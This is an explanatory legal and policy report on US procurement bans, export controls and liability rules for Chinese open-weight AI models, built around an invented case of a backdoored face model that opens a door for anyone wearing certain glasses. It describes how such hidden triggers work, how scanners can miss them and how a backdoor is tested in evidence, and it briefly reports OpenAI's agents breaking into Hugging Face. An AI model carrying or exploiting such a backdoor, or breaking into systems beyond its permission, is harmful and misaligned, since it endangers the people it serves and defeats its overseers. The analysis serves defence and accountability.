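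DHS's published reasons mostly concern data that DeepSeek stores in China, the Chinese government's legal access to it, and the tracking of users, rather than hidden triggers. Most of these problems don't arise when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own server. DHS also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited examined DeepSeek's iPhone app.

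The government can also use these powers against companies that aren't Chinese. The first FASCSA order, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss company Acronis from intelligence systems. In 2026, the Defense Department designated the American developer Anthropic a supply chain risk under FASCSA. The designation applied to any "covered article", a category that includes software and services, according to a March note by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The department also designated Anthropic under a second, defence-only power, but a federal court had blocked that second designation by July, according to a later Mayer Brown note (2026).

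### Cameras under Section 889

Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera when it is used for purposes such as public safety, guarding government buildings or monitoring critical infrastructure. It also covers services that use this equipment. Agencies may not buy the equipment or services, or contract with a company that uses them as a substantial or essential part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. This is stricter than Section 1532, which applies only to work on the defence contract.

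Section 889's ban covers a face model inside a Hikvision camera as part of the camera, but it does not cover the same model downloaded as a file and installed on an American camera. It would therefore stop a contractor from using a Hikvision door camera with an American face model, but not from using an American camera that runs an embedding model trained on data from the Chinese company DeepGlint. An inspector can read the maker's name on a camera but cannot tell from the casing which model it runs.

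### Private companies and the Commerce Department

State bans mostly do not apply to private companies. Texas and Virginia were among the states to restrict DeepSeek on government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. New York and Tennessee also restricted its use by government personnel. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) compares the concerns behind these early measures to those behind the federal rule against Huawei equipment.

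The Commerce Department has the broadest power over private companies. Under a 2019 executive order, it can block transactions in information technology from suppliers subject to a foreign adversary's control. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. Its rules count acquiring, installing or using technology as a transaction, so downloading a free model could qualify.

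Commerce has not used this power against Chinese open-weight models, and a court might block it from doing so. The executive order relies on an emergency powers law that exempts the import of information and informational materials. TikTok used that exemption in 2020 to win court orders against an earlier attempt to ban its app. It is unsettled whether a published file of weights counts as informational material.

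The administration has been considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Customers would learn where a model came from, but the measure wouldn't change what companies had to test.

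### What an Entity listing does

The Entity List is an export control. If the Commerce Department adds a company to it, anyone sending that company goods, software or technology covered by U.S. export rules needs a licence, which Commerce often refuses. The restriction applies only to what goes to the company, so an American doesn't need a licence to download weights the company has published.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is on the Entity List, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, but its GLM models remain available to Americans. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safety filters on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack. Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware instead, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

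A listing can still affect a company that does more than download a model. An American developer who sends Zhipu unpublished source code, for example in prompts to a model on Zhipu's servers, may be exporting technology and need a licence. Supplying Zhipu with advanced chips would also require a licence. A listing does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and it doesn't indicate whether their weights contain a backdoor.

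Commerce posted no additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and June 2026, the Miami Herald reported. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Entity listings and sanctions were both "on the table" for developers that copy American models. A House bill would push the government to consider both, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sanctions that block a company's property would go much further than a listing because they forbid most dealings with that company, and they could end a commercial partnership like the one through which Cursor used Kimi. Free downloads would again raise the question of whether they count as informational materials.

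The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who has to comply | Downloaded model file | Later model made from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Defense Department, and contractors on its work | Covered if DeepSeek or a High Flyer company developed it | Unclear if another company did the later training |
| Section 6604 | Operators of intelligence agencies' national security systems | Unclear, because the law refers to an application or service | Unclear |
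| DHS order | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Covered if it comes from DeepSeek or an affiliate | Probably covered if the product was built on DeepSeek's weights |
| Section 889 | Agencies and their contractors | Outside the law unless it is part of covered equipment or services | Same |
| Entity listing | Anyone who exports to the listed company | No licence needed to download published weights | Licence may be needed to send an unpublished version back |

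### Duties that apply whatever the origin

Private companies have the same general duties whether they use American or Chinese models. In the best-known facial recognition case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 of using the technology unfairly. Rite Aid had run it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC's complaint described thousands of false matches, after which employees followed customers, searched them or accused them of theft. In less than a week, the system supposedly recognised one enrolled person more than 900 times in stores across the country.

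According to the complaint, Rite Aid failed to properly test the system's accuracy before using it, control the quality of its images or monitor its mistakes. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. The ban would run until about 2029, but Rite Aid went bankrupt for a second time in 2025 and closed its last stores that October.

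The settlement doesn't bind other companies, and no court ruled on the FTC's claims, but it indicates what the FTC expects of companies that deploy facial recognition. The FTC's theory didn't depend on who made the software or whether anyone intended the mistakes. A store whose face model contained a backdoor could therefore face the same questions about testing and monitoring. Accuracy tests would probably have missed the backdoor, so the store's response to repeated false matches might matter more.

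Privacy laws also require companies to protect personal data. California and New York require reasonable security for many kinds of personal information, and Illinois requires reasonable care with face scans. Federal rules set more detailed requirements for health providers and financial companies, including a risk assessment. None of these laws requires companies to scan models for hidden triggers, but if a backdoored agent leaked customer records, a regulator could ask why the agent had access to both those records and the open internet. The same laws often require companies to supervise their service providers, but a company that downloads free weights may have no contract with the developer and therefore no provider to supervise.

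Contractors also risk liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor can't protect itself by refusing to ask its suppliers. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. If a contractor sends 12 monthly invoices while falsely certifying that it uses no DeepSeek products, and this causes the government to lose $200,000, the contractor could owe $600,000 plus about $170,000 in penalties, at the 2025 minimum of roughly $14,300 per invoice.

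Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify compliance with Section 1532 and that enforcement will follow. In 2025, the Justice Department settled with several companies that had accepted cybersecurity requirements and not met them. In a case over a Section 1532 certification, the offence would be the untrue statement, so the government wouldn't need to prove that the model contained a backdoor. A contractor who inquired carefully and got a false answer from a supplier would have a much better defence than one who certified compliance without asking.

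### What the House committees recommend

The joint House report of November 2026 contains 12 recommendations, which don't have the force of law. Four of them would matter most for hidden triggers:

- A provenance standard would set out how to record where a model came from.
- An AI bill of materials would help agencies trace affected products after somebody found a backdoor.
- A ban would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Federal cybersecurity grants couldn't pay for them either.
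- The government would evaluate Chinese models systematically, as Smalley reports. Its tests would have the same blind spots as existing scanners, but repeated tests on a large scale could settle disputes such as the one over Qwen3-Coder's insecure code.

The ban would change the most, because it would extend the treatment of DeepSeek to Alibaba, Moonshot and every other Chinese developer. An earlier bill by committee chairman John Moolenaar would also bar agencies from using AI from China and other foreign adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. Booz Allen wants the government to go further than either proposal and block Chinese and other untrusted models by default throughout critical infrastructure.

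### The dispute over bans

Supporters of a ban compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to trace than radio towers, because anyone can rename them and build them into other products. A ban would also let an agency refuse models from developers it has reason to distrust, even if scanners can't show that a model is clean.

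A general ban on published weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech, although weights are less readable than source code and may not get the same protection. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because of the data the app collected on Americans. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model that runs entirely on a U.S. server. The government has much more freedom to decide what it buys, which is why Chan and another analyst, Daniel Remler, favour procurement rules.

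Cost is another objection, since American models can be up to 30 times as expensive per token. Remler suggested that officials may worry about harming start-ups. According to Mint, the committees partly accept this concern and propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power.

A ban would also be hard to enforce because, as the chairmen note, a model's origin is difficult to trace. An agency could immediately exclude NVIDIA's Qwen-based Nemotron models because NVIDIA discloses their origin, but it might miss a model whose supplier conceals the base model. If suppliers lose contracts because they disclose a model's origin, a ban could discourage the disclosure that the provenance standard is meant to encourage.

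Uren argues that any AI system could have hard-to-detect security problems, so companies should plan for them wherever a model was made. He points to DoorDash, which told the committees that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails. Such controls also help against a republisher who has altered an American model, a threat that a ban based on origin would not cover.

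The two approaches can work together. Distrust of the developer is reason enough to choose another supplier for a weapons system or a police watch list, where one hidden failure could do great harm and tests can't rule it out. For a company that summarises support calls, limits on what the model can access would probably prevent more damage than a rule about its country of origin.

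## Who pays when a compromised model causes harm?

No known court judgment deals with harm caused by a backdoor in an AI model, though a case could have settled or gone unreported. For now, the only guide to who would pay is the general law on injuries, products and contracts. In the United States, most of that law is state law and varies from state to state.

In an invented example, an American integrator downloads a face embedding model from a hub, builds it into a door-entry system and sells the system to an office. The copy came from a republisher, who had fine-tuned a Chinese company's open-weight model. An intruder puts on a pair of glasses that acts as the trigger, and the system matches him to an employee and opens the door. He injures a receptionist and steals customer records. The receptionist loses $600,000 in medical costs and wages, and a jury would value her pain at $400,000.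 The theft costs the office $300,000.

The intruder and whoever planted the backdoor are most to blame, but they may have no money or be impossible to find. The receptionist would probably collect workers' compensation first and then sue the integrator for the rest.

### The intruder and the republisher

The receptionist can sue the intruder for battery, and the office can sue him for trespass and for taking its property. These claims are easy to win once the police have identified him, but few burglars could pay $1.3 million, and liability insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate injuries. A criminal court could order him to compensate his victims, but they would have the same trouble collecting.

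A republisher that planted the backdoor could be liable for fraud, because it deceived the people who downloaded the model, and for the injury, because it made the break-in possible. A disclaimer in its licence would not help much, because courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that excuse deliberate harm. California has had a statute to that effect since 1872.

The main obstacle is identifying the republisher. The receptionist could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the hub to hand over the account's email and network addresses. If the republisher used a throwaway account, those records might not reveal who they are.

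Some republishers are innocent, such as a hobbyist who merges two models without knowing that one contains a backdoor. The receptionist would then have to show that someone who gives away model files owes a duty of care to strangers behind a door that the model may one day control. Many courts would probably find no such duty.

### Is a face model a product?

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant was careless. Under strict product liability, a commercial seller pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts developed strict liability for physical objects and have often treated software as a service or as information, which strict liability does not cover.

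In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot app. A federal court in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead in May 2025. The court treated the app as a product where the harm came from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025). The blog AI Laws gives the lack of age verification as an example of a design defect.

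Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that it rejected the argument that software can never be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The ruling came at a stage when a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, as McGuireWoods notes, so no court ruled on whether the app was defective.

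Later cases haven't settled the question. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing features that harmed young users, but the court did not extend product liability to the platforms (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). California's courts have also consolidated twelve suits over psychological harm from ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In another suicide case, Google argued in May that product claims don't suit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

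Product law fits a door-entry system better than a chatbot, because a false match opens a lock rather than expressing an idea. The integrator probably also sells the software with a camera and a controller, so the receptionist can treat the whole system as the product. She would need to show that the weights themselves are a product only if she sued a company that had supplied nothing else.

### The foreign publisher

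The Chinese company that first published the model supplied a component of the finished system. Under the usual American rule, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and the combination was defective.

Google stayed in the *Garcia* case as an alleged component manufacturer. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports the mother's claim that Google had built the underlying model and "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. A publisher that only posts weights on a hub has not helped integrate them into an app. The receptionist would have to show that the publisher's original file contained the backdoor, but in the example the republisher added it afterwards.

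If the original file did contain the backdoor, the receptionist would still need an American court with power over the publisher. Under the Constitution, a state's courts can normally hear such a claim only if the company deliberately directed its business at that state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over a British manufacturer whose metal-shearing machine had injured a worker there, even though its distributor had sold machines in the United States. A developer that posts free model weights for the whole world has an even weaker link to any one state. A commercial partnership like the one that gave Cursor access to Kimi would make the claim easier.

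A dispute over defective Chinese drywall gives an idea of what to expect. Homeowners began suing in 2009. The manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, first ignored the cases, then argued that American courts had no power over it, lost that argument on appeal and settled for $248 million about ten years after the first suits. Thousands of homeowners shared the cost of the litigation, which one injured receptionist could not easily afford alone.

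In the same litigation, the court dismissed Taishan's ultimate parent, a company owned by the Chinese government, under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. This law protects foreign governments and companies in which they directly own a majority, with an exception for commercial activity. Alibaba could not use it because it is privately owned. A foreign government that had secretly ordered a backdoor probably could claim immunity, because courts generally allow injury claims against a foreign state only if the whole wrong took place in the United States.

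A claimant who wins in an American court might still find it hard to collect from a Chinese company. No treaty obliges China to enforce American judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some since 2017, but a claimant has a much better chance of collecting if the company has property in the United States.

### The hub

The receptionist might argue that the hub was careless to distribute the altered model or should have warned users. The main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars most claims that treat an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A hub that stores uploaded files for others to download looks like an ordinary case for this protection, and courts have applied it even when a service knew the material was harmful.

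No appeals court is known to have decided whether a file of weights counts as "information" under Section 230. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* points out that the court in *Garcia* did not address Section 230, so that case doesn't answer the question.

A claimant would have a better chance with a claim about something the hub did itself. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover a platform's own recommendations of other people's videos. Other courts disagree, but a claimant could use the same reasoning if a hub's trending list had led the integrator to the model. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), another appeals court allowed a claim that a website had failed to warn its users about a danger it had learned of from an outside source. A hub that confirmed a backdoor and told nobody might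 face a similar claim.

Strict product liability is poorly suited to a hub that hosts files for free. In 2020 a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery from an outside seller, because Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. A free hub doesn't control a sale in this way.

### The integrator and reasonable care

The integrator is the obvious defendant because it is an identifiable American company that sold the system. The receptionist could claim negligence, strict product liability or both.

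Courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. If the precaution prevents only some of the losses, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

Suppose one downloaded model in 10,000 contains a backdoor that somebody will use, and a scanner would catch half of them. For one break-in that costs $1,300,000, the expected saving from a scan is

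0.5 × 1/10,000 × $1,300,000 = $65.

A court would not expect a company to spend $2,000 on a scan with an expected saving of $65. But the integrator installs the same model at every customer. If a backdoor would lead to 100 such break-ins, the expected saving is $6,500, and skipping the scan looks careless. All these figures are invented, and in a real case the two sides would dispute each of them.

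The integrator can't escape liability by showing that few competitors scan their models. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner was liable for losing two barges in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other owners hadn't supplied radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Causation is a bigger problem for the receptionist. She has to show a more than 50% chance that a scan would have found this backdoor. If the best available scanner catches only 30% of such backdoors, her claim against the integrator for not scanning fails, even if a scan was cheap.

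The receptionist has a better claim if she points to a precaution that works even if nobody finds the backdoor. A PIN requirement would have stopped an intruder who had only the glasses, and a second face model might have stopped him too. She could argue that nobody should sell a door that opens on one model's match alone, since these systems make mistakes even without a backdoor.

### Does the intruder's crime let the integrator off?

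The integrator would also argue that the intruder caused the injury, not the model. Under general American law, a later crime doesn't excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord had let an apartment building's security decline while assaults and robberies increased. A federal appeals court held the landlord liable when a stranger attacked a tenant in the hallway.

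The result may depend on how broadly the court describes the risk. A broad description favours the receptionist, because everyone who sells a door-entry system expects intruders to try to get in. The integrator would describe the risk more narrowly, as an attack using a hidden trigger in a face model, and say that researchers had shown such attacks but nobody had seen one in real use. The published research would make that argument weaker than it would have been ten years ago.

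Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to *New Laws 2026*. The integrator can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

If the jury blames both the intruder and the integrator, the state's rule for dividing the damages matters a great deal. Suppose it assigns 80% of the fault to the intruder, who has no money, and 20% to the integrator. For the receptionist's loss of $1,000,000, the integrator would owe

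- $200,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share;
- $680,000 for negligence in California, where it would owe all of the $600,000 in financial losses but only 20% of the $400,000 for pain;
- $1,000,000 in a state where any liable defendant can owe the whole amount.

### Strict liability for a hidden flaw

A strict liability claim would avoid the argument about scanners if the court saw the backdoor as a manufacturing defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable even if it took every possible precaution. The integrator never intended the system to open the door because someone wore a certain pair of glasses. On this view, the backdoored model resembles a contaminated ingredient that a food company unknowingly bought from a supplier.

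The integrator would answer that every copy of its system has the same weights, so it built what it had designed. A court that agreed would treat the backdoor as a design defect. Many states then require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. The receptionist could again propose a PIN or a second model, but the integrator's cost and care would matter again. No court has had to choose between these two views of a backdoor.

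### The office

The receptionist normally can't sue her own employer for negligence. In exchange, workers' compensation pays her medical costs and part of her lost wages without proof of fault. It doesn't pay for pain, which is one reason she would also sue the integrator. If she wins, the compensation insurer can usually recover its payments from her damages. In Texas, private employers can opt out of workers' compensation, but their employees can then sue them for negligence.

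A visitor injured in the same attack could sue the office. The visitor might ask whether anyone supervised enrolment, whether the office had switched off a PIN requirement and how it had responded to earlier false matches. Supervision could decide the case if a colluding employee had enrolled while wearing the glasses, as in Le Roux and colleagues' attack.

The stolen records raise a separate problem because, under the economic loss rule, someone who suffers only a financial loss often can't recover it through negligence or product liability and has to rely on a contract. The rule would probably block a negligence claim by the office against the integrator for the $300,000, and would almost certainly block a product liability claim.

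Customers whose records the intruder took may want to sue the office. They have no contract with the integrator, and state courts disagree on whether the economic loss rule stops them from suing a company that held their data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed hospital employees to sue their employer for financial losses after hackers stole their records. In federal court, customers must also show concrete harm, which is difficult if nobody has yet misused the records.

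### Licences, warranties and indemnities

Developers often release open-weight models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which provide the files "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. Such a disclaimer can bind the integrator, which accepted the licence when it used the files, but not the receptionist, who never accepted it.

If the integrator compensates the injured person and then tries to recover the money from the publisher, the publisher would rely on its disclaimer unless the integrator could show deliberate wrongdoing. Sales law offers the integrator little help. The implied promise that goods are fit for ordinary use applies only to sales, and a free download probably isn't a sale. Even if it were, the words "as is" normally cancel that promise.

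The office's contract with the integrator is more useful. The integrator may have given a warranty that the system contains no malicious code, and it may have agreed to an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the office. But suppliers often cap what they owe at the fees for the past 12 months. If the office pays $20,000 a year, it would recover only $20,000 of its $300,000 loss. An office that worries about hidden triggers should therefore negotiate a higher cap for security failures and check that the integrator has the money or insurance to pay it.

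### How the receptionist would prove it

The receptionist's lawyers would first have to suspect a backdoor. The police might treat the entry as an ordinary false match or assume someone held the door open. By the time anyone suspects the model, the integrator may have replaced it in a routine update.

If the lawyers obtain the old model, an expert can test it on photographs of, say, 20 volunteers with and without the intruder's glasses. Suppose the model matches 19 of them to the same employee when they wear the glasses and none when they don't, while the original Chinese release matches none either way. This would be strong evidence that the glasses are a trigger and that the rule entered the model after that release. If the original release also responded to the glasses, suspicion would move to its developer or to someone who had poisoned the developer's data.

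The experiment would not show that anyone planted the rule on purpose, because a model can learn a similar shortcut by accident. Intent would matter in a fraud claim against the republisher but much less in a product claim against the integrator, since a door that opens for anyone in a certain pair of glasses is unsafe whether or not someone planted the rule deliberately.

The other evidence is spread among several organisations:

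| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Entry log with photo and similarity score | Office, or the integrator if it runs the system online | Whom the system matched, and how close the match was |
| Enrolment photos | Office | Whether an employee enrolled wearing the trigger |
| Deployed model file and its hash | Integrator | Which exact version opened the door |
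| Original model file and its hash | Publisher, hub | Whether the integrator's copy differs from the first release |
| Upload history and account details | Hub | When the altered file appeared, and which account uploaded it |
| Scan reports | Integrator | What the integrator checked, and whether it ignored a warning |
| Training data and code | Publisher | Whether the original developer's training created the backdoor |

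If the file on the office's system has the same hash as the one the republisher uploaded, the integrator didn't introduce the backdoor, although it may still be liable for selling it. A different hash proves little by itself. A clean scan report helps the integrator defend against a negligence claim, but not if the backdoor counts as a manufacturing defect.

American courts can order both sides to hand over relevant records. If one side deliberately destroys electronic evidence in a federal case, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to that side. Neither power helps when the system never kept a log or a foreign publisher refuses to produce the training data.

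### Insurance

The integrator's general liability policy would normally cover the receptionist's injury. Insurers often exclude the disclosure of confidential data from these policies, so covering the stolen records may require a separate cyber policy. Many cyber policies exclude bodily injury, so a company with only one of the two would be uninsured for part of the loss from the break-in.

If a foreign government was behind the backdoor, a cyber insurer might refuse to pay. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. The insurer would usually have to prove that the exclusion applied, which could be as hard as proving who planted the backdoor.

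### Federal and state bills

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue over AI products under federal law. PolicySoup's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products.

The bill would settle several of the questions in the door-entry example. It defines AI systems as products. LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act* notes that the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies an AI product, which could cover both the republisher and an integrator that fine-tunes a model. Foreign providers would have to designate an American agent, so claimants could deliver legal papers without going through a foreign government, though they might still have trouble collecting any money.

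The office would face less risk under the bill. A deployer could be liable if it modified or misused the system, but it could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Claimants would have four years to sue. They could also sue over harm that happened before the bill became law, which may raise constitutional objections.

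In June 2026, the bill's last recorded action was still its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it has become law by then.

California's SB 813 became law in September 2026 without the "certification shield", the provision that would have mattered most in court. Pillsbury explained that an early version of the bill would have given developers a defence against some claims if an approved private body had certified their system. An integrator with a certificate might then have defeated the receptionist's claim without any argument about the backdoor.

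The version the governor signed has no such defence. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A jury could therefore hear that the integrator had passed an audit and still find it liable. Audits are voluntary, and missing one of the standards doesn't by itself create liability. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for auditors, so few defendants could use such an audit before then. An audit of the integrator's procedures also might not show whether this particular model had a backdoor.

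### If the system is sold in Europe

An American integrator that sells the same system in the European Union faces stricter rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date, so products first sold on 9 December are included.

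The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, which settles in the EU a question that is disputed in American law. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the receptionist worked in an EU office, she could claim against the integrator as the manufacturer of the door-entry system. Because the integrator is outside the EU, she could also claim against the company that imported the system.

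The republisher and the Chinese publisher might escape liability because the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In the preamble, the European Union describes such software as having openly shared source code and being free for users to run, change and redistribute. Some open-weight models don't fit that description. InsightFace's pretrained models, for example, are free only for non-commercial research.

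A company like Alibaba may not qualify for the exclusion either, since it could be giving away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Under the directive, free supply is commercial if it happens in the course of business, but according to the preamble, putting open-source software in an open repository isn't enough to make the supply commercial. Courts will have to decide how these rules apply to a large company's free models.

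The exclusion does not protect a manufacturer that builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product. According to the preamble, the manufacturer can be liable for defects in that software, while the software's author is not. If the component came from a commercial supplier, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover from the other. A republisher who substantially modifies a model and supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer.

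Two of the integrator's American arguments would fail. A contract or licence can't limit what the integrator owes the receptionist. The intruder's crime doesn't reduce the integrator's liability either, and the preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. In the earlier calculation, the integrator would owe the full $1,000,000 even if a court thought the intruder was 80% to blame, provided that national law allows the $400,000 for pain.

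The directive also makes the receptionist's claim easier to prove. Once she has shown that it is plausible, a court can order the integrator to disclose evidence. If the integrator refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect was likely. The preamble lists machine learning as one source of such complexity. The integrator can try to rebut either presumption.

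The integrator's best remaining defence is that a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The integrator's own knowledge doesn't matter. If a published scanner could have found the backdoor, the defence would probably fail, even if most companies had never heard of that scanner. An attacker who used one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable constructions might unintentionally give the integrator a defence, although their proofs don't cover ordinary face models. The relevant knowledge also includes discoveries made while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example because it can send out updates. An integrator that sold an apparently clean system in 2027 might therefore have to test it again when better scanners appeared. EU countries may restrict this defence under strict conditions, as Matheson's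 *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes.

The directive wouldn't compensate the office for the stolen records, because it covers only people, not companies. It also covers only certain kinds of damage, including injury and the destruction or corruption of personal files. The preamble distinguishes destruction from a data leak, so customers would have to claim under data protection law.

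Claimants can't yet rely on the new rules everywhere, because each country has to put the directive into its own law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), twelve countries, including Germany and Italy, had only draft laws around September, and seven others had taken only initial steps. Matheson reported that Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December. If a country is late, an injured person normally can't enforce the directive against a private company and may have to use the older national law, which doesn't clearly cover software.

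Italy has gone further, with separate rules since 30 September for anyone harmed by an AI system. These rules presume causation unless the defendant rebuts it, and let the person harmed claim directly from the defendant's insurer (Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October over whether to bring back a separate proposal on AI liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Britain's Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). The Commission expects to report in late 2027, so an American integrator selling in Britain still faces the older rules.
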